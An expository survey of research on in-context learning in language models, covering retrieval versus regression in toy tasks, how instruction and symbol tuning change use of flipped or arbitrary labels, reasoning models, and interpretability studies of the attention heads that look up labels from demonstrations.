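With regression problems, researchers can count the training tasks exactly. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, defined each task by eight hidden coefficients and gave the network up to 16 examples of it. They then compared its answers with those of two ideal methods, which estimate the list of coefficients w as follows:

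```
retrieval:   w  =  sum over training tasks i of   weight_i × w_i
             weight_i  ∝  exp( - E_i / 2σ² )

regression:  w  =  ( XᵀX + σ²I )⁻¹ Xᵀy
```

The retrieval method is the Bayesian average over known tasks. E_i is the total squared error of task i on the demonstrations, and σ² measures the random noise in the outputs. Tasks that fit the demonstrations badly get almost no weight. The other method, ridge regression, needs no list of known tasks. It calculates the coefficients directly from the demonstrations' inputs X and outputs y, while keeping the coefficients fairly small. (I is the identity matrix, and T marks a transposed matrix.)

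Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the retrieval method and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, their answers moved towards ridge regression. More training on the same tasks brought the networks closer to retrieval when the number of tasks was below a threshold, which lay between 16,384 and 32,768, and closer to regression when it was above. Networks trained on enough tasks could therefore solve new ones almost as well as possible.

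Both methods are Bayesian. Retrieval uses a prior that contains only the training tasks, while ridge regression uses one that covers all possible coefficients. The result is therefore evidence against the assumption that a network's prior contains only the tasks it trained on, but not against the broader idea that in-context learning is Bayesian inference.

Retrieval predicts the training data better than regression does, so it is surprising that a network would use regression. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains this as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Retrieval requires the network to store every task, which adds a lot of complexity when there are thousands. The paper models the network's answers as a weighted average of the two methods, with weights that shift during training. With three adjustable numbers, this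 model predicted the answers almost perfectly in regression, classification and a task about drawing balls from urns.

Further training can also undo generalisation. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small transformers to predict sequences of ten symbols and found two thresholds in the number of training tasks. Below the lower threshold, the networks only memorised. Between the two, they first solved new tasks and later went back to retrieving old ones. Above the upper threshold, they appeared to keep generalising indefinitely. Different circuits carried out memorisation and generalisation.

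A single network can also both retrieve tasks it saw in training and learn new ones from the prompt. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, gave three common tasks 90% of the training data and divided the rest among many rare ones. With enough rare tasks, a network did both. In a task about predicting rolls of a biased die, removing one part of the network's internal state more than wiped out the benefit of context on the common tasks, but eliminated only 12% of the benefit on new ones. Removing another part eliminated 4% of the benefit on the common tasks and 96% on the new ones.

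The studies differ on what limits memorising. Gibson and colleagues attribute their upper threshold to the network's limited capacity to store tasks. Yan and colleagues found that making the network 16 times wider only delayed the shift to learning. Keeping the amount of data per rare task constant prevented the shift over the range they could test. In their setup, networks generalised because they saw too little of each rare task to memorise it.

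Language may well have the same structure, with a few very common tasks and many rare ones. Yan and colleagues compared how language models handle familiar tasks, such as translating words into French, and unnatural variations of them. In most of the 12 models they tested, which had 0.5 to 8 billion weights, they found internal patterns similar to those in the small networks. But they did not intervene in the models, so the evidence that language models work like the small networks is still indirect.

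How new a task is may also be a matter of degree, with a less sharp line between old and new tasks than these experiments suggest. In the theory of *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026), a network can solve a task it has never seen by locating it among known "anchor" functions and combining their answers. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound on the error that becomes looser as test tasks move further from the training tasks.

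## How later training changes the balance

After pre-training, developers usually train a language model to follow instructions and often to reason at length before it answers. Instruction tuning tends to make models better at using meaningless labels but worse at following flipped ones. Fine-tuning on arbitrary labels can undo much of that loss. The evidence on reasoning is newer and less consistent, partly because few studies compare the same model with and without reasoning.

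### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many tasks that come with written instructions and often demonstrations. Flan-PaLM is PaLM after instruction tuning on about 1,800 tasks, so differences between the two models come from that tuning. Wei, Lu and colleagues did not make the same comparison between GPT-3 and OpenAI's instruction-trained models, because they could not tell what else differed between those models.

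With "foo" and "bar" as labels, Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM on average. The gain was largest at the smallest model size, where Flan-PaLM beat PaLM by 9.6 percentage points and nearly matched the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. With flipped labels, PaLM followed the flips better than Flan-PaLM at every size and on every dataset tested. PaLM's accuracy against the original labels fell as low as 31%, while no version of Flan-PaLM fell below chance.

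It may seem odd that the same training helps a model learn a mapping and hinders it from following one. But if demonstrations and word meaning have separate effects, both can grow at once. Here is an invented example, with preferences in nats:

```
                                      before tuning    after tuning
effect of demonstrations                   1.0              1.5
effect of word meaning                     0.6              2.0

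meaningless labels (first row only)        1.0              1.5
flipped labels (first minus second)        0.4             -0.5
```

Instruction tuning could plausibly have this effect because its labels are ordinary words and its demonstrations are correct. The prior and the example pairs lead to the same answer, so training can strengthen the model's use of both and never penalises it for relying on a label's usual meaning.

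Part of the gain with meaningless labels may simply come from the model getting better at the tasks themselves. A model that has become better at judging sentiment will also do better when the labels are "foo" and "bar", even if it is no better at matching symbols to classes. At 8 billion weights, Flan-PaLM scored 28 points higher than PaLM on the film reviews of SST-2, but 23 points lower on SUBJ, which involves telling subjective sentences from objective ones. SUBJ was not among Flan-PaLM's tuning tasks. If the other datasets were, the gains on them may partly come from practice.

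Instruction training does not always prevent a model from following flipped labels. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which had such training, still reversed an estimated 84% of its answers. In newer models, instruction training can have a modest effect. In Krishna Kumar's experiment, the base version of LLaMA-3.1-8B reversed about 65% of its answers on SST-2, and the instruction-tuned version reversed about 53%. Fang and colleagues found similar gains from a reversible cipher in base and instruction-tuned models, which suggests that instruction training weakens learning from examples only when the examples conflict with priors.

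### When the prompt contains new information about a person

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, found a similar split in Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of each model on tasks where the examples provide information the model cannot already have, such as how a particular person answered earlier survey questions. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in only seven. On ordinary tests of ability, it lowered accuracy in two of 24 comparisons and raised it in eight.

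Tuning damaged the probabilities more than the answers. On one survey of people's values, Gemma's accuracy fell only from 42.1% to 40.4%, but its average loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10 nats. This means the typical probability it gave to the person's actual answer fell from 22% to less than 2%. The tuned model gave far too much probability to its wrong answers.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning creates very strong priors or involves too many tasks with a single correct answer. They also trained the base models on long series of examples from varied sources, such as one person's answers in random order. On new tasks, the resulting models were as accurate as the base models in ten of fifteen comparisons, better in three and worse in two. So fine-tuning does not in itself make a model inflexible.

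In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tracked the loss of flexibility during fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism over collectivism, and then instructed them to answer from the other side. The models could take either side at first, but with more training they increasingly chose the trained side whatever the instruction. In most of these cases, the models also failed to identify which of two answers expressed the other view. Extra training on identifying the views restored much of the lost ability and left the models' usual preference mostly intact.

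These prompts contained instructions instead of demonstrations, so they do not test task learning directly. They do show that training can give a model a strong default without making it unable to depart from that default.

### Training on arbitrary labels

Symbol tuning removes the clues that let a model do well in training without using the examples in the prompt. Its developers fine-tuned Flan-PaLM on 22 classification datasets after deleting the instructions and replacing the labels with arbitrary symbols, drawn from about 30,000 numbers, letter combinations and unrelated words. Each training prompt had two to ten examples per class. A symbol that meant "positive" in one prompt could mean something else in the next, so the model had to use the examples to find the right answer.

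*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* tested the result on 11 datasets that neither round of fine-tuning had used, with four demonstrations per class and symbols the models had not seen in training. The table gives average accuracy before and after symbol tuning, where guessing would score 42.4%.

| Model | Instructions and ordinary labels | Ordinary labels only | Instructions and symbols | Symbols only |
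|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM, 8 billion | 63.9 → 57.6 | 61.6 → 54.3 | 42.4 → 58.2 | 44.2 → 52.8 |
| Flan-PaLM, 62 billion | 74.3 → 75.5 | 70.0 → 70.8 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 50.5 → 60.3 |
| 62 billion, longer pre-training | 77.3 → 78.9 | 70.3 → 74.5 | 56.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 62.1 |
| Flan-PaLM, 540 billion | 82.2 → 84.4 | 77.4 → 78.8 | 70.7 → 80.0 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

After symbol tuning, all four models were more accurate when the labels were symbols. The smallest model became less accurate with ordinary labels, perhaps because the tuning had partly overwritten its prior knowledge.

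Every model gained more with symbols when the prompt contained instructions. The instructions name the task, so the model only has to learn from the demonstrations which symbol stands for which class. Symbol tuning therefore seems to help more with matching new labels to a task the model has already identified than with working out the task from examples alone.

Some gains went beyond classification, however. Symbol tuning made models more accurate at working out how one list of numbers had been changed into another, for example by removing the last element. Accuracy rose by 18.2 points at 8 billion weights, 11.1 at 62 billion and 3.6 at 540 billion, although the tuning data contained no tasks of this kind.

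The tuning data contained no flipped labels either, yet the models became much better at following them. Average accuracy, scored against the flipped labels, rose by 26.5 points in the smallest model, 33.7 in the 62-billion model and 34.0 in the largest. Flan-PaLM had started far below chance, so these gains raised the average only to about chance, which matched or exceeded PaLM's average before instruction tuning. On three of the six datasets, the models clearly followed the flipped labels after the tuning.

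The researchers also mixed symbol-tuning data with ordinary instruction data. With only 16% symbol-tuning data in the mixture, the models gained most of the improvement on meaningless labels, but their accuracy on flipped labels kept rising as that share grew. This may be because models need few examples to learn that any word can serve as a label, while ordinary instruction data keep reinforcing the usual meanings of labels.

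MetaICL is a version of GPT-2 Large that was trained further on many tasks in the format of a few-shot prompt, with their natural labels. Min and colleagues found that random labels in the prompt lowered its scores by only 0.1 to 0.9 points, less than in most other models. They suggest that this kind of training teaches a model to use the easiest clues, such as the format and the set of possible labels, and to ignore which label goes with which input.

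The contrast with symbol tuning supports this explanation, but the comparison is not controlled. MetaICL has 774 million weights, less than a tenth as many as the smallest symbol-tuned model. A small drop in performance with random labels is also weak evidence either way. A better test would be to train two copies of one model on the same tasks, one with natural labels and one with symbols.

### Learning to use stored facts

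Fine-tuning can also improve task recognition. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, small transformers learned facts from artificial text but could not use example pairs to recall the right kind of fact until the researchers fine-tuned them. A similar task with real facts would be to complete "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," with "Greece".

The researchers fine-tuned a network on such prompts for half of its 256 subjects, and it could then also answer prompts for the other half. Fine-tuning had not taught it the facts about the other half, so it must have learned a general way to work out which kind of fact a prompt requires.

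Fine-tuning on sequences that still had one to five "grammar" tokens between subject and attribute worked about as well. These tokens were too few to identify the kind of attribute reliably, so the network had to infer it from the other examples.

GPT-3 could complete a similar list of people and nationalities after pre-training alone, so language models do not always need fine-tuning for this. Each artificial training text described only one subject, whereas real text contains many lists and tables that compare several.

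### Do the two abilities compete?

If training can strengthen priors at the expense of flexibility, task recognition and task learning might also compete during pre-training. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, using checkpoints, or copies of models saved at different stages of pre-training. Their 11 models had between 410 million and 12 billion weights and included the Pythia family. At each checkpoint, they measured task recognition by accuracy with random labels and task learning by accuracy with arbitrary symbols.

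They counted competition whenever one score rose and the other fell by more than one point each between two checkpoints. They measured its intensity by dividing the size of the fall by the size of the rise. Competition occurred in every model they examined, and more than half the time in some. Models with more intense competition tended to do worse with correct labels at the end of pre-training (correlation of -0.591).

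These figures are limited evidence, because two unrelated scores that rise and fall at random would move in opposite directions about half the time. Accuracy with random labels is also an imperfect measure of recognition, because it can fall when a model relies more on how the examples pair inputs with labels.

The correlation is uncertain too. Even if it covers all 11 models, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Larger Pythia models generally had less intense competition, and larger models are usually better at in-context learning, so model size could explain part of the correlation. Within a single model, competition even tended to coincide with improvement. In MiniCPM-2B, accuracy with correct labels rose in 78% of the intervals with competition.

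The study does show that the best checkpoint for one ability is often not the best for the other. The researchers combined the predictions of two such checkpoints, and the two small models together outperformed a single model more than twice their combined size.

### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards steps that lead to correct answers. In principle, such a model could compare the demonstrations, propose a rule and check it, instead of giving the first answer it generates.

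Early results for reasoning models were discouraging. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave models short records of games and asked them to state the rules, in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*. In the chess version, some pieces moved in familiar ways, while others followed invented rules, such as moving in a straight line and then one square diagonally. Most models identified more than 90% of the familiar rules. On one invented rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which do not reason at length, were right 55 to 65% of the time, while the reasoning models were right less than 25% of the time.

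The models differed in more ways than their reasoning training, so the training may not be the cause. For example, the researchers compared DeepSeek-V3 with a much smaller version of DeepSeek-R1. But they also found that a more structured way of reasoning improved accuracy without retraining, so at least part of the problem lay in how the models reasoned.

Worked examples can also hurt performance. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes five reasoning models, from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, that did worse on hard mathematics and science questions when the prompt included solutions to related problems. This is weak evidence about task learning, because the models already knew how to approach such problems and did not need to learn a new mapping.

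Results from late 2026 are more favourable. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, gave models a few numbers drawn at random around a hidden mean, along with a description of where that mean was likely to be. An ideal Bayesian would combine the two as follows:

```
estimate  =  (c × m + n × average of the demonstrations) / (c + n)

c  =  (standard deviation of the demonstrations / standard deviation of the description)²
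```

Here m is the mean given in the description and n is the number of demonstrations. Suppose the description gives the hidden mean as 510 with a standard deviation of 30, and the demonstrations have a standard deviation of 60. Then c is 4, so the description carries as much weight as four demonstrations. If two demonstrations average 450, the best estimate is (4 × 510 + 2 × 450) / 6 = 490.

A more precise description was worth about 35 demonstrations to the ideal Bayesian. No model got even a third of that value when it answered without reasoning. With reasoning, four of the six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, came very close to the ideal predictions.

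In another version, the prompt included a warning that the description had a 10% chance of being wrong. An ideal Bayesian then relies on the description less when the demonstrations contradict it, and the description is worth about five demonstrations. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 matched this with reasoning, but without reasoning the description was worth only about one demonstration to them.

Nguyen and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on and off and changed nothing else, so that comparison measured the effect of reasoning while answering, not the effect of the training that made reasoning possible. The prior was also given as a number in the prompt, which a model can put into a formula. A model's associations with a word like "positive" come from pre-training, and it may not correct for them in the same way.

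The closest thing to a test of how reasoning training affects the use of learned priors comes from the unusual pictures, such as the peacock with three legs. Wang and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen3-VL, one trained to reason at length and one trained to follow instructions, at 4 and 32 billion parameters. Given demonstrations, the two versions were equally accurate at both sizes. But these scores combine ordinary pictures with ones that contradict prior knowledge, so they could hide a difference in how often each version overrides its priors.

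## What happens inside the network

Experiments on the internals of language models suggest that recognition and learning are partly separate processes. In models with three to four billion weights, researchers have traced how the network finds the right label when the labels are meaningless. The network stores each demonstration's class at that demonstration's label, then looks up the label whose class matches the query's. The pairing of class and label can be new to the model, but the model learned the classes during pre-training.

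### Switching parts off and transplanting them

A transformer processes text in layers, and each layer adds to a long list of numbers that makes up each token's internal state. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, while feed-forward blocks process each token's state separately. Researchers can test what a part does by switching it off, which means replacing its output with an average over many prompts, or by copying its output from one prompt into another. In an example from *Deeper Insights Without Updates* (2024), a researcher records a part's output for "The Eiffel Tower is in" and inserts it while the model reads "The Colosseum is in". If "Paris" becomes more probable, the part carries information about the landmark or its location.

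### Heads that recognise labels and heads that choose between them

Yang and colleagues looked for attention heads that specialise in task recognition or task learning. A language model has a vector for every token it can output, and a token becomes more probable as the final internal state points further in that token's direction. The researchers scored each head by comparing its output, a, with the vectors u of the labels:

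```
recognition score  =  length of the part of a that lies in the space spanned by the label vectors

learning score     =  average over wrong labels of  a · (u_correct - u_wrong)  /  recognition score
```

Suppose two labels have vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. A head that adds 3 in the direction of each label has a recognition score of 4.2 and a learning score of zero, because it adds equally to both. A head that adds 1 in the direction of the right label and subtracts 1 in the direction of the wrong one scores 1.4 on both measures.

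Yang and colleagues calculated these scores from prompts with eight demonstrations, using 50 queries from each of seven datasets. They then switched off the 3% of heads with the highest scores of each kind. In Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, switching off the recognition heads reduced the share of answers that matched an available label from nearly 100% to about 20%. Switching off the learning heads reduced that share by only about 10% but lowered accuracy by about 30%, so the model usually still gave an available label but was much worse at choosing the right one.

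Recognition heads give more weight than other heads to the labels in the demonstrations, while learning heads attend mainly to the query. Recognition heads tend to be in later layers, so the network does not simply identify the possible labels first and then choose between them. The same recognition heads tend to score highly across datasets, while the top-scoring learning heads vary more from task to task.

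Many of the recognition heads are induction heads, which find earlier occurrences of the current token and copy what followed them. In the film prompt, the colon after "Sentiment" comes before every label, so an induction head at the last colon can copy both "positive" and "negative". This helps the model recognise the available labels but not choose between them. The strongest tenth of induction heads ranked on average in about the top 20% for recognition but around the middle for learning.

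A head can also get a high learning score by using the usual meaning of the label words. But switching off the learning heads hurt performance about as much when the labels were "0" and "1" instead of words, so these heads do more than apply that meaning. When the researchers scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts, which left nothing to learn, switching off the same heads had little effect.

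Switching off the recognition heads had little effect when the labels were "0" and "1". If these heads identified whatever labels appear in the demonstrations, they should matter for digits too. Some of them may identify only ordinary words, while other heads may identify digits.

### A lookup table in the prompt

Yang and colleagues found which heads matter for each process, but not how the heads work together. Gao and Gao traced the whole process in three base models: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Their prompts contained up to twelve demonstrations, each a short sentence from one of two classes with a meaningless label. The figures below are for Qwen3-4B unless another model is named.

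In these models, each label in the demonstrations works like an entry in a lookup table. The model's internal state at that label contains the label and the class of the sentence before it. When the model reaches the query, attention heads find the entries whose class matches the query's and copy their labels.

Attention heads can do this because they use two vectors from each earlier token, a key and a value. The key determines how much weight the head gives that token, and the value is the information the head copies. If the lookup-table account is right, the class should affect the answer through the keys and the label should affect it through the values.

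Gao and Gao tested this with pairs of prompts that differed in one respect. When they swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, the model's preference moved by 7.18 nats towards the other label. (A preference of 1 nat makes one label about 2.7 times as probable as the other.) Transplanting only the values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86% of this change. In another test, they replaced one demonstration's sentence with a sentence of the other class but kept its label, which moved the preference by 2.87 nats. Transplanting the keys at the label tokens in the same layers reproduced 2.35 nats of that shift. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class moved the preference by only 0.08 nats, so the class of a sentence affects the answer much more than its wording.

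### One query, step by step

Here is a prompt similar to those Gao and Gao used, with sentences about food labelled "foo" and sentences of praise labelled "bar":

```
The rice simmered in coconut milk    -> foo
a gripping and tender novel          -> bar
a delight from start to finish       -> bar
The bread cooled on a wire rack      -> foo
The onions softened in butter        ->
```

The table shows how the parts that Gao and Gao identified would process it. Several of the steps overlap. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35.

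| Layers | Position | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | Labels | Sixteen heads detect that "foo" and "bar" have each appeared before |
| 10–23 | Labels | About twenty heads store "food" at each "foo" and "praise" at each "bar" |
| 20–23 | Last arrow | Several heads collect the signal that labels repeat, which switches on the lookup |
| 22–23 | Last arrow | Two heads help record that the sentence about onions belongs to the food class |
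| Mainly 21–29 | Last arrow | Reader heads match this class with the two "foo" entries and copy "foo" |
| 22–34 | Last arrow | Twenty-four "brake" heads make the most recent label, "foo", less probable |
| 30–35 | Last arrow | Copier heads use the copied information to make "foo" more probable |

In this example the brake heads work against the right answer, "foo", because it is also the most recent label. They are useful on average because the reader heads give too much weight to recent demonstrations. Switching off the brake heads nearly tripled the average preference for the right label, but left the model biased towards whichever label came last. This may partly explain why the order of demonstrations affects a model's answers.

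The lookup involves about ninety reader heads, and no single one is essential. Switching off the most important reader lowered the preference for the right label by 0.09 nats, while switching off the twenty most important together lowered it by 0.74. One reason is that each head can directly change the output by at most about 0.2 nats, so a clear preference requires several heads. The heads also carry somewhat different information. When Gao and Gao switched off seventeen readers and then amplified three others, the three could not make up for the loss.

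Gao and Gao also tested whether the heads they identified could do the lookup alone. At the last arrow, they kept 189 heads and replaced the output of all the others. The model preferred the right label at least as strongly as before, but keeping 189 random heads instead did not work. The complete network still processed the rest of the prompt, so this test confirms how the model finds a stored label but not how it stores the classes.

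### Why repeated labels matter

The lookup depends on whether labels repeat. The model found the right label only about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, compared with 60 to 80% with two and 96% with six. When no label repeats, the reader heads give most of their attention to the first token in the prompt and copy nothing useful. Inserting the signal for repeated labels into the network moved attention back to the demonstrations and raised the model's preference for the right label.

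This helps explain why models often fail to answer with labels that appear only once in the prompt. However, Gao and Gao could show only for Qwen, and not for the other two models, that the heads that detect repeated labels affect the final answer.

Experiments with small transformers trained from scratch suggest why such a switch might develop. With every version of the training data, the networks learned to look up labels, but the switch appeared only when non-repeating labels gave no clue to the answer. Ordinary text may have a similar effect, because most words followed by an arrow or a colon are not labels that a model should copy later.

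### When the label words have a meaning

With ordinary label words, the answer also depends on what the words mean. Gao and Gao used the results with ordinary and flipped labels to estimate both effects in Qwen3-4B, at 2.87 nats for the demonstrations and 2.52 nats for word meaning. The other two models gave similar results. Gao and Gao conclude that the effect of word meaning arises outside the lookup circuit and enters in the later layers, where it competes with the copied labels.

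Their evidence for this is less direct than their evidence for the lookup itself. Removing most of the feed-forward blocks reduced the preference for the right label by a similar proportion whether the labels were ordinary words or meaningless. The drop was 3.8 nats with ordinary words and 1.1 nats with meaningless labels, but the preference was about three times as large with ordinary words to begin with. Switching off later heads outside the circuit was more informative, because it raised the effect of word meaning by about 2 nats in all three models. The network evidently has heads that suppress the usual meaning of labels and are not needed for the lookup.

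Instruction tuning raised the effect of the demonstrations in Qwen3-4B to 7.30 nats and the effect of word meaning to 6.75 nats. Both grew about two and a half times, so their relative size hardly changed. Flan-PaLM, by contrast, followed flipped labels less well after instruction tuning. The effect of tuning may depend on the training data, and Gao and Gao examined only one tuned model.

Prior knowledge can also interfere with a model's use of a particular pair from a prompt. *Task Schema and Binding* (2025) describes transplants between prompts that pair names with sports or foods. Transplants that carried the general task, such as naming a food, shifted the model's answers towards that category in every trial. Those that carried a particular pair, such as "Tim" with "basketball", produced the transplanted answer in only 62% of cases, and worked less often when the model's prior was strong.

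### Where the mapping is stored

In *Interpret and Improve In-Context Learning via the Lens of Input-Label Mappings*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a similar sequence of steps in Mistral-7B. They gave the model film reviews with meaningless labels and identified the directions along which its internal states varied most (the principal components). In layer 15, one of these directions corresponded to words such as "happy" and "sad", although no such words appeared as labels. When they pushed the internal state towards the negative end of this direction, the label for negative reviews became more probable and the other label less probable.

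Sun and colleagues describe this direction as the stored input-label mapping. But words like "happy" and "sad" show only that the model has sorted the reviews by sentiment, which it could do from pre-training. They do not show the new information, that one end of the direction goes with "foo" and the other with "bar". The experiment shows that the network connects sentiment to these arbitrary labels before it answers, since changing the sentiment changes which label it prefers.

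Another test provides better evidence of how the model uses the pairing. About 5% of attention heads, mostly in layers 18 and 19, noticeably affected the answer. These heads attend to the labels in the demonstrations, especially the label that matches the query. When the researchers swapped the attention that twenty of the heads gave to the two labels, accuracy fell from 100% to 11%. Similar swaps between other words in the prompt had almost no effect, so the answer depends on how these heads divide their attention between the labels. The fall does not prove that the model switched to the wrong label each time, because switching off the most important heads also lowered accuracy well below the 50% expected from guessing, to about 24%.

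Sun and colleagues also trained only 32 of the model's 1,024 heads on classification tasks with arbitrary labels. Average accuracy on four other tasks rose from 69% to 84%, compared with 76% after training 32 random heads and 73% after training the whole model. Training the whole model lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 52% to 31%, while training the selected heads barely changed it. A model can therefore get better at using demonstrations without losing much of its prior knowledge.

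### Working out the answer, then finding the word

If the classes come from pre-training and the labels from the prompt, a model should be able to work out the answer before putting it into the required words. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) tests this by taking an internal state from a prompt with the labels "true" and "false" and inserting it into a prompt where "cat" and "dog" stand for the same two answers.

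In suitable layers, the transplanted state made the model answer "cat", the second prompt's label for the same answer as "true". If the state had contained only the word "true", the model should have answered "true". The researchers located the two steps in particular layers of several models, including Gemma-7B.

The first step, working out the answer, is therefore largely independent of the label words. The second step, choosing the label, has to use the demonstrations when the labels are arbitrary, because nothing in pre-training links "cat" with a true statement. This is consistent with the lookup Gao and Gao describe, in which the network first determines the query's class and then finds the matching label.

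### How demonstrations add up

A lookup works only when the right answer already appears in the prompt. If the demonstrations pair France with Paris and Japan with Tokyo, the model cannot answer the query "Kenya" by copying a label. It has to infer that the task is to name a capital and then recall "Nairobi" from pre-training.

For such tasks, researchers have found function vectors, which are the combined outputs of certain attention heads at the end of a prompt. Adding a function vector to the model's internal state can make it perform the task when the prompt has no demonstrations. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, a vector built from recognition heads raised zero-shot accuracy on classification tasks to about the few-shot level. Vectors from learning heads helped less with classification but worked better at writing positive or negative film reviews.

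Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, studied how individual demonstrations contribute to a function vector. They blocked the network's attention so that the end of the prompt had access to only one demonstration and the query, which gave them a separate vector for each demonstration. They then compared the vector for the full prompt with a weighted sum:

```
v_full  ≈  w1 × v1  +  w2 × v2  +  ...  +  wn × vn
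```

In Gemma-2-2B, the sum pointed in nearly the same direction as the full vector (a cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 means the same direction). Adding the sum to a prompt without demonstrations recovered most of the full vector's effect on the answers. The model therefore seems to combine a separate contribution from each demonstration, much like a weighted vote.

The attention weights depend on how clearly each demonstration identifies the task. In a past-tense task, for example, "cut → cut" could also mean that the model should copy the word, but "go → went" rules that out. Wang and colleagues wrote prompts with ten demonstrations, only about three of which were unambiguous. In the past-tense task, the three clear demonstrations received 61% of the attention in the normal network. When the researchers stopped the demonstrations from exchanging information, that share fell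 to 32%, close to the 30% expected if all ten counted equally.

This differs from the lookup, where the weight of a demonstration depends on whether its class matches the query. In most of the ambiguous tasks, replacing the other demonstrations changed which ones received the most attention, while replacing the query mainly changed the total attention they received. A model that works this way uses the demonstrations, because "go → went" and "go → go" point to different tasks. But it uses them mainly to choose between tasks it has already learned, which is closer to task recognition.

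Gibson and colleagues found a similar contrast in small transformers trained on sequences of symbols. One circuit retrieved memorised rules by summarising the whole sequence and using the summary to select the rule from the network's weights. Another circuit handled new rules by finding earlier occurrences of the current symbol and using what had followed them.

### New pairs, familiar classes

These studies suggest that the two sides of the dispute describe different parts of the same process. When the labels are meaningless, the model learns from the demonstrations which label goes with which class. Changing these pairs changes the answer, so this counts as task learning under Pan and colleagues' criterion. But the model could already distinguish food from praise, or good reviews from bad ones, before it saw the demonstrations.

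Gao and Gao tested what happens when the model lacks a suitable class, using rules based on, for example, the third letter of a word or digits. The internal state at the end of the prompt contained no simple representation of these classes, and the model did not learn the rules no matter how many demonstrations it received. When the researchers inserted the missing class information at the labels and at the query, accuracy on one of these tasks rose from 50% to 71%. The lookup could use the classes once they were present, so the main obstacle was that the model had not formed them itself.

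This fits the earlier results with scrambled reviews, where models could no longer sort the texts by sentiment and usually failed to learn the labels. But Gao and Gao describe the link between missing classes and failed learning as a correlation, which does not show that every model is limited to classes it learned in pre-training. The largest Codex model learned to classify lists of numbers with some success. A larger model may be able to form a useful class from the demonstrations, or may already represent more classes than a small one.

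### Small models and simple tasks

The detailed circuit applies to short sentences, two classes and at most twelve demonstrations. Gao and Gao found the same kinds of heads in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion weights, but did not test larger models or tasks with long answers. Even in these models, a formula that predicted the heads' attention well for prompts with twelve demonstrations failed for prompts with eighteen. Information from the reader heads reaches the output more directly in Llama than in Qwen, where much of it passes through later layers first.

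The lookup is probably not the only way the model reaches an answer. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference* (2024) describes a similar circuit, and disabling its main steps seriously reduced performance, but the paper also reports other mechanisms that solve the same tasks in parallel. Wang and colleagues studied simple mappings between words, mostly in a model with 2 billion weights. Evidence from models with more than 30 billion weights shows that recognising the labels and choosing between them are partly separate, but it shows less completely how the steps connect.

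These experiments also study models that answer immediately after reading the prompt. A reasoning model's answer depends partly on text it has already written, so it could learn rules that it would miss in a single pass through the network.
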